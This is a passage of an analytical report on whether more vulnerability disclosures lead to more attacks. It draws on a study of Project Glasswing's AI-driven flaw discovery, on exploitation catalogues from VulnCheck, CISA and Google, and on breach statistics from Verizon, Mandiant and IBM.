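WannaCry's operators earned little from the free exploit code. The ransomware first demanded $300 per machine, so 200,000 payments would have brought in $60 million, but the operators collected roughly $140,000. They had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, so victims had little reason to pay. A group with a working payment system could have earned far more from the same exploit.

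### Project Glasswing

EternalBlue is a poor guide to ordinary flaws, because few of them allow malware to spread by itself. A sudden increase in disclosures in 2026 provides better evidence. On 7 April that year, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could defend their own software and open-source software. The model was much better than publicly available ones at finding and exploiting flaws.

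In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) used the project to study how defenders and attackers respond when some firms can suddenly find many more flaws. The firms with access were IBM, which joined in May, and the twelve launch partners, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Independent researchers who search other companies' software for flaws did not get access.

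Mosk compared these 13 firms with two other groups. The first is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap routers, which never had access because Anthropic's terms barred them from all its models. But they are smaller than the 13 firms and disclose flaws under different national rules. The second is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. They are more similar to the Glasswing firms, but some may have received the model on 2 June, when Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations without naming them, so Mosk ended that comparison in May.

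In both comparisons he measures how much more the Glasswing firms' numbers changed than the other group's. This removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in attacks. The method works only if both groups' numbers would have changed by the same amount without the project. To check this, he repeats the comparison with the Chinese firms as if the project had launched a year earlier, and finds no effect.

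From April to September, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more flaws per firm per month, compared with 29 before the launch. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Microsoft's disclosures rose from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 a month between June and September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671.

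Relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40%. This comparison leaves out the summer, when disclosures were highest. It may also understate the model's effect, because some of the 26 firms could be among the more than 40 further organisations, which Anthropic did not name, that got access at the launch. Independent researchers also moved their effort towards other firms' software. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than they otherwise would have, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms.

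However, the 120% figure may include the effects of AI other than Mythos Preview. In February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that the Chinese firms were also barred from using. When Mosk accounts for that release separately, the increase after the Glasswing launch falls to about 63%.

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. Vendors fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and the main Linux distributors passed on fixes, as quickly as before. But these measures include only flaws that became public. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Most of the flaws the partners found may therefore have been waiting for a fix.

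### What attackers did with the extra flaws

Mosk combined the KEV catalogues of CISA and VulnCheck to find out which flaws attackers used, and he used four collections to date the first public exploit code for each flaw. He can therefore count the flaws with public exploit code separately from the flaws attackers used, which many discussions mix up.

Relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, the share of newly disclosed Glasswing flaws that had public exploit code within three months stayed about the same. The number of Glasswing flaws with public code therefore rose by about two thirds, roughly in proportion to disclosures. Relative to the Chinese firms, that number rose less than disclosures did.

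The number of exploited flaws did not detectably change. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that someone exploited before publication or within three months after it. The total number of flaws had grown, so the exploited share fell. The share exploited within one month fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%.

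The exploited share could have fallen even if the firms were not finding flaws before attackers did. Many zero-days become public because someone detects an attack, but a flaw that a model finds by reading code has usually not been used in one. Adding thousands of such flaws lowers the exploited share even if attackers carry on as before. If the firms were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should fall. Mosk found no significant change in that number, though he notes that attackers had probably prepared many of the zero-days of mid-2026 before the launch.

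The extra flaws looked about as dangerous as the earlier ones, judging by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. The average score of the Glasswing firms' flaws did not change relative to either group. But a new flaw's score rests largely on what kind of flaw it is and whether anyone has written an exploit for it, so it is an imperfect guide to the real danger.

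### Do attackers have limited capacity?

Mosk writes that we should expect this pattern if attackers have limited capacity and choose the disclosed flaws that offer the highest return. The extortion group in the Docklane example behaves this way, since having more exploits would let it choose better ones but not carry out more attacks.

His data are consistent with this reading but too imprecise to establish it. By his reading, attacks on the Glasswing firms did not double, but they could have risen or fallen by a moderate amount. His estimates and standard errors imply the following ranges for the change relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms.

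| What Mosk counts | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited within one month | +11% | −54% to +164% |
| Flaws exploited within two months | −20% | −61% to +63% |
| Flaws exploited within three months | −34% | −68% to +38% |
| Zero-days (exploited by the day of disclosure) | −29% | −73% to +84% |
| N-days (first exploited in the three months after disclosure) | −20% | −78% to +191% |
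| Flaws with public exploit code within three months | +65% | −2% to +179% |

The three-month count rules out a doubling, but it includes zero-days, which attackers found without help from disclosure. The n-day count, which covers flaws first exploited after disclosure and within 90 days, is a more direct test of whether attackers exploit newly published flaws. It includes only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period, so it is compatible with almost a tripling. The uncertainty may be greater still because there are only 13 Glasswing firms.

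Three months may also be too short to tell. Mass attackers who keep an exploit for about two years, as in Allodi and Massacci's data, would have had no reason to adopt a new Glasswing flaw by the summer of 2026, even if they were planning to use one later. Evidence of attacks can also be slow to appear, and for the Chinese firms' exploited flaws, the median delay between publication and the first evidence was 175 days.

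Every exploited flaw also counts equally, so one that a single spy uses against one ministry adds as much to the total as EternalBlue would. If attackers used the same number of flaws each month but hit twice as many victims with each, Mosk's figures would not change.

Even if attackers are at full capacity, the data don't show which capacity has run out. Attackers may lack people to work through victims' networks and negotiate ransoms, as in the Docklane example, and then more exploits would lead to few additional attacks. Or they may lack people who can turn a published flaw into a reliable exploit. Exploit development would then be what limits them, and readily available working code would lead to more attacks. The number of exploited flaws could stay level in both cases.

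The growth in public exploit code is some evidence that a shortage of code is not what limits attacks. Attackers could choose from about two thirds more flaws with published code, but did not visibly use more of them. However, much published code is only a proof of concept, which someone still has to make work against real targets, and the attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, which can do much of that work. Glasswing therefore gave attackers more information about flaws and, to some extent, more code to download, while their own ability to write exploits stayed roughly the same. Mosk expects that once attackers have comparable models, the balance between attackers and defenders will depend on their relative abilities.

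Good defence could produce the same figures without any limit on attackers. If users install patches before anyone can attack, the new flaws are of little use, and even attackers with plenty of spare time would ignore them. Mosk observed when software makers released patches but not when users installed them, so he could not test this explanation.

### Why more disclosures need not mean more attacks

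The older studies found that disclosing a flaw leads to more attacks on it, or at least earlier attacks. Mosk found that a large increase in disclosures led to no detectable increase in the number of exploited flaws. Both findings can be true because attackers can shift effort from one flaw to another.

Suppose attackers can carry out 1,000 attacks a month and use ten flaws, with 100 attacks on each. Makers then disclose ten more flaws. The attackers adopt two of the new ones and drop two old ones that most owners have patched. They still use ten flaws and carry out 1,000 attacks a month. But attacks on each adopted flaw rise from 0 to 100, so a study of only those two flaws would make disclosure appear to have a large effect.

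Mitra and Ransbotham offer the best evidence that attackers move from one flaw to another. They found that full disclosure changed the timing of attacks but not their total. Their data show attackers leaving a flaw, but it is an inference that the same attackers moved to other flaws. Nobody has yet followed a set of attackers from one flaw to the next and counted all their victims.

The total of 1,000 can still rise if novices who had no other way to break in start attacking, or if an exploit reduces the work per victim. EternalBlue reduced that work for WannaCry's operators by replacing stolen passwords with automatic spread. Exploits that good are rare, so their effect could be lost in an average over thousands of disclosures even if one of them caused most of the harm in a given year. A study like Mosk's might also miss the effect because no such exploit appeared in the months it covers.

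Defenders have limited capacity too. Full disclosure sped up attacks most in periods when many flaws became public, possibly because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. The Glasswing firms created such a period in the summer of 2026. Software makers seem to have kept up with repairs for the flaws they disclosed, but their customers had several times as many patches to install. If customers fell behind, a larger share of attacks would succeed, and counts of exploited flaws or attempted attacks would not show it.

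## How many disclosed flaws are attacked, and how soon

Mosk studied one surge in disclosures by a small number of companies. Catalogues of exploited flaws cover much more software and go back years, so they give a broader view of how many disclosed flaws attackers use. But they have no comparison group, and their counting methods differ.

### Many exploits, few exploited flaws

VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for about 10,500 flaws in 2025. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared that year. If all 884 were among the 10,500, attackers would have newly exploited about 8% of the flaws with exploits. The true share is probably lower, since attackers also use unpublished code.

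Attackers exploited 29% of the 884 flaws on or before the day their CVEs were published, and another 9% within the next month. For 36%, the first evidence of an attack came more than a year after publication.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 and 194 in similar periods of 2024 and 2025. If attackers had been waiting for more flaws to become public, this number should have risen as more were published.

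VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new CVEs by mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). If the 1.4% ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws still held, about 1,400 flaws would have been newly exploited in under eleven months, far more than the 884 in 2025. A steady ratio would mean that exploitation was growing as fast as disclosure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines VulnCheck's catalogue with CISA's and two others, had 674 new listings by the end of August, or 84 a month. This suggests that growth in exploited flaws was still slow at that point.

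CISA's own list has grown faster. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that additions were up 37% on the year by the end of September, while new CVEs were up 105%. The list had already grown by 30% the year before, without a comparable surge in disclosures. Growth has since sped up, with 118 new entries from September to November 2026, about twice the 58 in the same months of 2025, according to monthly figures in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*. Three months are too few to establish a trend, and November 2025 was unusually quiet, with 11 entries. But attacks often come to light months after disclosure, so the first effects of the summer's disclosures should appear at around this time.

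Attacks on OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use for patient records, were both fast and selective. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 CVEs for the software. VulnCheck set up decoy copies in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 internet addresses. The attackers used only six of the new flaws, along with two from earlier in the year.

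### Google's count

Google Threat Intelligence Group found faster growth in exploited flaws than VulnCheck did. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. According to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, the group recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 11 to 18.

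The group attributes most of this growth to n-days, and suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches, announcements and proofs of concept. It counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. An earlier review by Google Threat Intelligence Group gives a more exact figure of 90 zero-days for 2025, which leaves 37 n-days, or about 3 a month. The 2026 average leaves 6 or 7 n-days a month. By this arithmetic, n-days roughly doubled, but zero-days still account for about half of the total increase. Attackers used those zero-days before patches were available, so studying patches can't explain that half. Disclosure probably can't explain much of it either, since makers usually disclose a flaw and release its patch together.

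The mix of exploited flaws has also changed. In 2025, attackers exploited 28 flaws that Google rates as high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026 they exploited 75, about four times the monthly rate. A Google analyst quoted in Greig (2026) says exploits for high-risk flaws tend to be reliable and usually work on a wide scale. If the rating is sound, harm may have grown faster than the number of exploited flaws.

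Google's main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust, a program that technicians use to control other people's computers remotely. An AI research agent called Hacktron discovered the flaw, and the public learned of it in February 2026. Within four days of disclosure a group was using it to break into networks, and within a week five more groups were doing the same. The groups took over accounts with greater privileges, stole data and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency.

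Disclosure helped these six groups, which either wrote a working exploit within days or obtained one. However, Google doesn't report how many organisations they broke into, or what they would have done that week without the disclosure.

### Why the percentages differ

Google reports that attackers have exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% is about six times as high, mainly for two reasons.

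VulnCheck's 1.4% is a ratio between two different sets of flaws. It divides all flaws with new evidence of attacks, including those published years ago, by the CVEs published in the same six months. Google counts only flaws that became public in 2026. We can make VulnCheck's figure more comparable by taking only the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication:

200 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 0.6%

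Old flaws therefore account for more than half of VulnCheck's ratio. The rest of the gap between VulnCheck's and Google's figures comes mostly from differences in coverage. Google counts only the attacks it tracks itself, while VulnCheck collects evidence from many organisations, 79 of which were each the first to report at least one attack in early 2026. A third of the flaws VulnCheck counted were in systems for managing websites, many of them in small add-ons for WordPress.

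Monthly rates are easier to compare than percentages, because the number of CVEs doesn't affect them.

| Catalogue | What it counts | Per month in 2025 | Per month in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age with first evidence of attack | 74 | 83 (January to June) | +12% |
| CISA | Flaws of any age added to its list | 20 | 30 (to 27 November) | +46% |
| Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the period | 11 | 18 (January to August) | +67% |

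The CISA row uses VulnCheck's count of 245 additions for 2025, and the 324 additions in 2026 from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

Narrower catalogues of exploited flaws have grown faster than broader ones. From January to August 2026, new CVEs were published at a rate roughly three quarters above the 2025 average. Google's count of exploited flaws rose almost as fast, so the exploited share hardly fell. In VulnCheck's count, attackers used few of the additional flaws. One explanation is that more attackers are exploiting flaws with serious consequences, which CISA and Google are more likely to list, while attacks on small websites have continued at about the same rate. But Google's count is based on only a few dozen n-days, and Google may have become better at detecting attacks.

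Garrity found 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. He concludes that flaws discovered by AI are no more likely to be exploited than others, since 1.3% is close to 1.4%. But the 1.4% is a ratio that includes attacks on old flaws. The rate for recent flaws is 0.6%, so attackers have exploited the AI-discovered ones about twice as often.

This could be partly chance, since there are only 14 cases, and some of the 1,061 flaws may have been public for more than a month. It may also reflect which software researchers choose to examine with AI. Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others, and thinks this is mainly because researchers direct AI agents at important infrastructure.

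Garrity is also sceptical about the flaws that Anthropic reported under Project Glasswing. The company listed about 23,000 findings, but he could trace only 126 published CVEs, of which attackers had exploited one. The low number of attacks is weak evidence about the other findings, since outsiders could not look them up.

### How soon attacks begin

VulnCheck's median time from publication to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers seem to have become faster, but the change is smaller than it sounds. About 38% of the exploited flaws in 2025 were attacked within 31 days, and about 40% were in early 2026. The median moved because of flaws first attacked between a month and a year after publication. There were only 228 of these in 2025, so attacking a few dozen of them sooner would be enough to move the median by 40 days.

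Other sources give very different figures. The security firm Rapid7 found that serious flaws were exploited in an average of three days (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). It also found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days for flaws first attacked after disclosure.

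Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time to exploit from the release of the patch, so an attack 30 days before the patch has a time of −30 days. The mean fell from 63 days to below zero in seven years, according to *Google confirms AI built a zero day for mass exploitation*, an article by the security vendor Zafran that cites Mandiant's M-Trends 2026 report. A few very early attacks can pull a mean below zero.

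Suppose attackers exploit five flaws. Spies use one of them secretly for 300 days before the patch, and criminals exploit the others 2, 80, 90 and 100 days after it:

mean = (−300 + 2 + 80 + 90 + 100) ÷ 5 = −5.6 days

The median, the middle value, is 80 days. Defenders had at least two days to patch four of the five flaws, and more than two months for three of those, although the mean would suggest they had no time. If the spies had started 600 days before the patch instead of 300, the mean would fall to about −66 days, but the median would still be 80.

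Mandiant also studies a different set of flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite its review of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, of which 97 (70%) were zero-days. That share is far above the 29% of VulnCheck's flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication. A study of recently disclosed flaws also can't include those that attackers will first exploit three years later, but it can include attacks that began any number of years before disclosure. Both the high share of zero-days and this imbalance lower the mean.

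A negative mean therefore reflects the growing share of zero-days among the flaws Mandiant studies at least as much as it reflects faster use of published flaws. Publishing less exploit code could affect only the attacks that begin after disclosure, which are the majority in VulnCheck's data.

### Which exploits attackers use

Much of the published exploit code doesn't work. VulnCheck's staff review exploits that people post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They used to accept about 51% of these entries, but only about 45% in 2026, according to *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026). The most common reason for rejection is that an entry contains no exploit, only a summary, a placeholder or a program that checks for the flaw. The next most common is fake code written by AI. Some entries are traps that contain malicious software.

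GitHub supplies only 14% to 20% of the exploit code that VulnCheck tracks, and the share of exploits that are genuine may be higher or lower in other sources. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had reviewed about 17,800 exploits and write-ups from all sources that year, about 40% more per month than in 2025. If GitHub entries grew at the same rate, the number of genuine ones rose by only about a quarter. Anyone who counts entries without checking them will overestimate how much AI has added to the supply of exploits.

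Many exploits also duplicate each other. Shoaib, Suh and colleagues collected 14,933 proofs of concept for 7,031 flaws, about two per flaw, in *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026). They found that exploits written by different people for the same flaw attack the same part of the program. A second exploit may be more reliable than the first, but it rarely gives attackers access to additional machines.

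Defenders also use public exploit code. Shoaib and colleagues built a system that turns a proof of concept into rules for detecting attacks in server logs. It detected attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws they tested. For 33 of those flaws, public code had appeared before the first published detection rule, typically 22 days earlier. Withholding code can therefore delay detection as well as attacks.

Attackers concentrate on software they can reach from the internet. Of the 884 exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in 2025, 191 were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls, and 163 were in systems for managing websites. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws.

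A published proof of concept is a weak guide to which flaws will be attacked. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) compared exploited flaws with similar flaws that nobody had attacked. Doctors had used the same method to link smoking to lung cancer. Choosing flaws to patch by their official severity score worked no better than choosing at random. A public proof of concept was a better warning sign than the score, and the sale of an exploit on the black market was the best of the three.

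Sellers offer what they expect criminals to buy, so this doesn't prove that the sales caused the attacks. Allodi's *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examines the trade more closely, using data from a prominent Russian cybercrime forum. Exploits there cost at least as much as companies paid researchers who legally reported similar flaws. New exploits replaced old ones more slowly than many experts had assumed. Exploits were used in attacks more often when they were cheaper and attracted more activity on the forum.

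These prices are some of the best evidence that exploits can be scarce. Criminals paid for exploits even though thousands of proofs of concept were free, so a reliable exploit must have saved them work or given them access they lacked. If cheaper exploits lead to wider use, a further fall in price could increase attacks. But price and use are only correlated, and sellers may charge less for an exploit because many people already have it.

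### Faults in the records

Some attacks go undetected, so catalogues of exploited flaws grow when people look harder. In October 2025 VulnCheck began using a network of decoy machines. That month it added 25 flaws to its catalogue based on attacks on the decoys, and no one had publicly reported attacks on 22 of them, according to VulnCheck's *November 2025 research highlights* (2025). Attackers may have been exploiting those 22 for years. The decoys were running throughout the first half of 2026 but for only part of the previous six months, so some of the 10% growth between those periods may come from better detection.

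The OpenEMR case has the same problem. VulnCheck knew where to put its decoys because it had published many of the flaws itself. None of the eight exploited flaws was on CISA's list when Baines wrote in December. Similar attacks on software that nobody was watching could be missing from every catalogue.

Late detection makes recent flaws look safer than they are. A flaw disclosed in August 2026 had only weeks to appear in Google's count, while one from January 2025 had more than a year and a half. The share of 2026 flaws known to be exploited will therefore rise as evidence comes in. The number of new CVEs is also an unreliable denominator. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by new CVEs, because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which increases their number even if programs contain no more flaws.

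Wrong dates also make attackers look slower than they are. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that for 2,401 of 3,756 exploited flaws, the recorded date of the first attack was actually the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Catalogues often add old flaws in batches, as CISA did when it listed 287 on its catalogue's first day. In all, 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalogue listed or imported a batch. The attacks had begun earlier, sometimes by years.

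Other errors make attackers look faster than they are. One catalogue had used the flaw's publication time as the listing date for 11% of its entries, which made their time to exploit zero. VulnCheck warns that an attack on the day of publication doesn't always mean a zero-day, because people sometimes know about a flaw long before it gets a CVE. VulnCheck itself published the CVEs for 81 of the exploited flaws in its 2025 count.

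Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement used a mislabelled data feed that logged published exploits as attacks. This is the most damaging error for the question of whether exploits limit attacks, because anyone who used those dates to test whether published code leads to attacks would have found a perfect match between two events that were actually the same entry. The researchers caught the mistake because they could trace each date to its source. Readers of many commercial reports can't make the same check because those reports publish only totals.

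Studies disagree on how soon exploit code becomes public. Shoaib and colleagues found a median of 12 days after disclosure for serious flaws on CISA's list that have public code. An earlier study by Householder and colleagues, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, found a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 among 3,164 flaws with public code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own median is 610 days, but their feeds probably recorded much of the code long after its authors posted it.

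### What a low rate can show

A low rate of exploitation shows that not every published exploit leads to new attacks. It is much weaker evidence that attackers already have all the exploits they want, because most published exploits may be useless to them.

Suppose that half of the code for 10,500 flaws works, that a tenth of those flaws affect software on many exposed machines, and that 60% of the remainder give an attacker real control:

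10,500 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 315

If attackers use 300 of these flaws, the rate is under 3% no matter how many of the others are useful. If those 300 account for almost all the good exploits, another 50 good ones could lead to more attacks, but 10,000 poor ones would not. If 3,000 of the flaws are useful, 50 more good exploits would probably make little difference.

As in the work-averse model, an intruder who can enter a clinic's OpenEMR server through one flaw has little need for the other hundred. Attackers ignored more than 90% of the new OpenEMR flaws, but the few they used may have been their only way into some clinics. The rate would be low whether disclosure gave them that access or they already had another way in.

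Attackers' response to changes in the supply of flaws is more informative. VulnCheck's count of early attacks stayed level, and Mosk's result for the Glasswing firms was similar, which suggests that most attackers were not waiting for more flaws. But attackers rushed to exploit BeyondTrust and OpenEMR, and n-days doubled in Google's count, which suggests that some will quickly exploit a flaw that gives easy access to valuable systems. Both can be true if good exploits are scarce and ordinary ones are plentiful. In that case, an AI system that produces thousands of exploits for obscure programs matters less than one that produces a few reliable exploits for widely used firewalls.

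## How intruders get in: the record of breaches

Unlike catalogues of exploited flaws, breach records count victims, including those whose attackers used no exploit. They can therefore show how often attackers get in through exploits compared with stolen passwords or deceptive phone calls.

### Verizon's count

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, published by the US telecommunications company Verizon, is one of the largest collections of breach records. It covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. A breach here means that someone obtained data without permission, so failed break-ins don't count.

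Almost a hundred organisations, including incident-response firms, police forces and cyber insurers, supply cases to Verizon. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly reported breaches, and describes every case in the same terms. The percentages for entry routes exclude cases where nobody knows how the attackers got in, as well as breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access.

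Of the roughly 20,000 breaches that remain, 31% began when an attacker exploited a flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing accounted for 16%. The share that began with stolen credentials, meaning passwords and other proofs of identity, fell from 22% to 13%.

A third of that fall comes from a change in counting. Verizon added a category for pretexting, in which the attacker holds a conversation with the victim, for example by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a password. Some of these cases would previously have counted as stolen credentials. Without the new category, the share for stolen credentials would have been 16%.

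The rise in exploitation may also partly reflect how Verizon collects cases. This year it gathered more data in bulk on ransomware and on large extortion and spying campaigns. A campaign that uses one exploit against hundreds of companies can add hundreds of breaches to the total. The stated margin of error, under one percentage point, covers only random sampling, not changes in who supplies the cases.

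### Why other firms report different shares

Two other large reports also rank exploits as the most common way in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the firm's own investigations in 2025. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) combines incident investigations with other material, such as monitoring of criminal markets and tests in which clients pay IBM to attack them. An IBM press release (2026) attributes 40% of incidents to exploitation, and Computer Weekly reports that misuse of valid accounts made up just under a third.

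| Source | Cases | Began with an exploit | Began with stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches from almost 100 contributors | 31% | 13% |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations | 32% | 9% |
| IBM | Incidents its security team observed | 40% | Just under a third |

Definitions explain part of the difference. Mandiant counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE. IBM writes about attacks on "public-facing applications" and lists misconfiguration among the causes, so its 40% probably covers some weaknesses that have no CVE.

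Mandiant also splits the other routes into more categories. In 10% of its cases, the intruder used a foothold that another group had already established. Mandiant lists these as "prior compromise" even if the first group got in with an exploit. Voice phishing is a separate category, at 11%. If IBM classifies break-ins by how the attacker logged in rather than how they got the password, it would count many of these cases as misuse of valid accounts.

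The mix of clients matters at least as much. Attackers got in through exploits in 51% of the cases Mandiant investigated in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but in 28% of those in the Americas. A firm with half its clients in each region would report about 40%, the same as IBM, even if attackers treated its clients just as they treated Mandiant's. Exploits were also the way in for 27% of Mandiant's ransomware cases but only 6% of its cases in cloud systems, where attackers more often used phone calls and stolen passwords.

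Regional figures can also change sharply from one year to the next. In Mandiant's cases from Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, the exploit share fell from 64% to 33%. The near agreement between 31% and 32% in the table is therefore partly luck. The reports do support the rougher conclusion that about a third of the serious break-ins professionals investigate begin with an exploit.

### After entry

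Attackers use exploits mainly to get in. Verizon recorded exploitation as the first step in 31% of breaches and at some point in 32%, so few breaches that began another way seem to have involved an exploit later. Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but appeared at some point in 39%. Investigators may miss some later exploits, since many case records lack technical detail.

Contributors supplied that detail for a smaller set of incidents. In 9% of them, attackers exploited a flaw to gain greater privileges on a machine or network they had already entered. (Verizon also writes that 83% of incidents involved no such exploit, which would imply 17% rather than 9%, but both figures are low.) In 20% of the incidents, attackers extracted passwords from the operating system.

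Once inside a network, intruders mostly move between machines using the same programs as the victim's own technicians. Security software has trouble flagging these programs when the company itself installed them. Mandiant found remote desktop software in 22% of its investigations, the file shares that Windows reserves for administrators in 19%, and SSH, a standard tool for logging in to distant machines, in 13%. Exploits for moving between machines were not on its list of the ten most common techniques. In the complex intrusions that Verizon studied, attackers' use of commercial remote-management software rose by 240% in a year, while their use of purpose-built backdoors fell by 27%.

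More exploits would therefore do little to speed up what intruders do after they get in. The major exception is EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry and NotPetya used to spread between machines.

Once inside, intruders also have an easier time in some networks than in others. Verizon reports on maps of the permissions inside companies' networks, which show how an intruder could move from an ordinary account to a powerful one. In 16% of organisations, an intruder with a low-level account had roughly an 80% or better chance of reaching a key administrator's account or system. The maps leave out the chance that someone notices the intruder. Still, getting in is most of the difficulty in networks like these, so a new exploit that provides entry is more useful to an attacker there than in a well-guarded network.

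### How long flaws stay open

Verizon examined scans from more than 13,000 organisations for flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. On average, organisations had fully fixed 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. They had fixed another 58% on only some machines and had left 16% untouched. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days, up from 32.

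The typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. A separate set of scans counts every affected machine, so one flaw on 50 computers appears 50 times. That count rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year, although the number of organisations barely changed. Defenders fixed about 343 million of these cases within 28 days, up from 216 million the year before, but the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%.

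Suppose 10,000 servers run a program with a newly listed flaw, and their owners patch at the 2025 rate. After a week, 6,000 to 7,000 servers are still open to attack. After four weeks, 3,500 are still open, and about 900 look likely to stay open indefinitely. At the 2024 rate, only 2,700 would be open after four weeks. Once a reliable exploit is public, it works against every server still open, so the number of open servers sets the upper limit on its victims.

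Few attackers reach that limit. A group that can handle 12 ransom negotiations a year has more than enough targets among the 900 servers that stay unpatched. Self-spreading malware is an exception, because it can infect every unpatched machine within reach. The example also simplifies the data, which count time from when a scanner first detects the flaw and include many machines that can't be reached from the internet.

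Attackers keep using old exploits for years. Verizon looked at 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had tried to exploit in the previous 12 months. Almost half showed activity nearly every day, and four fifths of those had received CVEs before 2024. Criminals who sell access to hacked networks were still offering entry through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two sets of flaws in Microsoft's mail-server software, two to three years after disclosure. Some of these sellers may have broken in early and waited to sell, but the access still worked.

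Attackers abandon other flaws. After 30 days without an attack on a flaw, the chance that attacks will resume within the next month falls by about half. It halves again by 90 days, and a third time by about nine months. Verizon suggests that attackers can maintain only a limited number of exploits and scanning systems at once, and adds that AI could remove this limit. This agrees with Mosk's reading of the Glasswing data.

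In each of the four years studied, organisations fixed only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week. If a surge in disclosures delays important patches, existing exploits keep working longer.

### AI or slow patching?

Press accounts disagree about why exploitation rose. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) emphasises AI, which it says has in some cases cut the time attackers need from months to hours. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame slow patching more than AI. The first account is closer to Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point 2026 industry wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces that exploits have overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years and sets this "in an AI world". The release also says that the data predate the latest AI models.

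The full report is more cautious and closer to CPO Magazine's version. Verizon devotes several pages to organisations' limited capacity to patch, and attributes the rise in one common type of breach to several large cases in which owners had left flaws unpatched. It says only that attackers' use of AI "may explain some of the changes". Verizon tests neither explanation, and warns in its appendix on methods that the data can show correlation but not cause.

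Slow patching can't be the whole explanation either. Organisations patched faster in 2024 than in 2022 or 2023, yet the share of breaches involving an exploit reached a record 18% in the report based mainly on that year. Attackers also exploit some flaws before a patch exists. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days of this kind. For the SAP and Microsoft flaws, Google's analysts tracked at least six groups that attacked before the patch and nine more that began afterwards, and faster patching could have stopped only the later groups.

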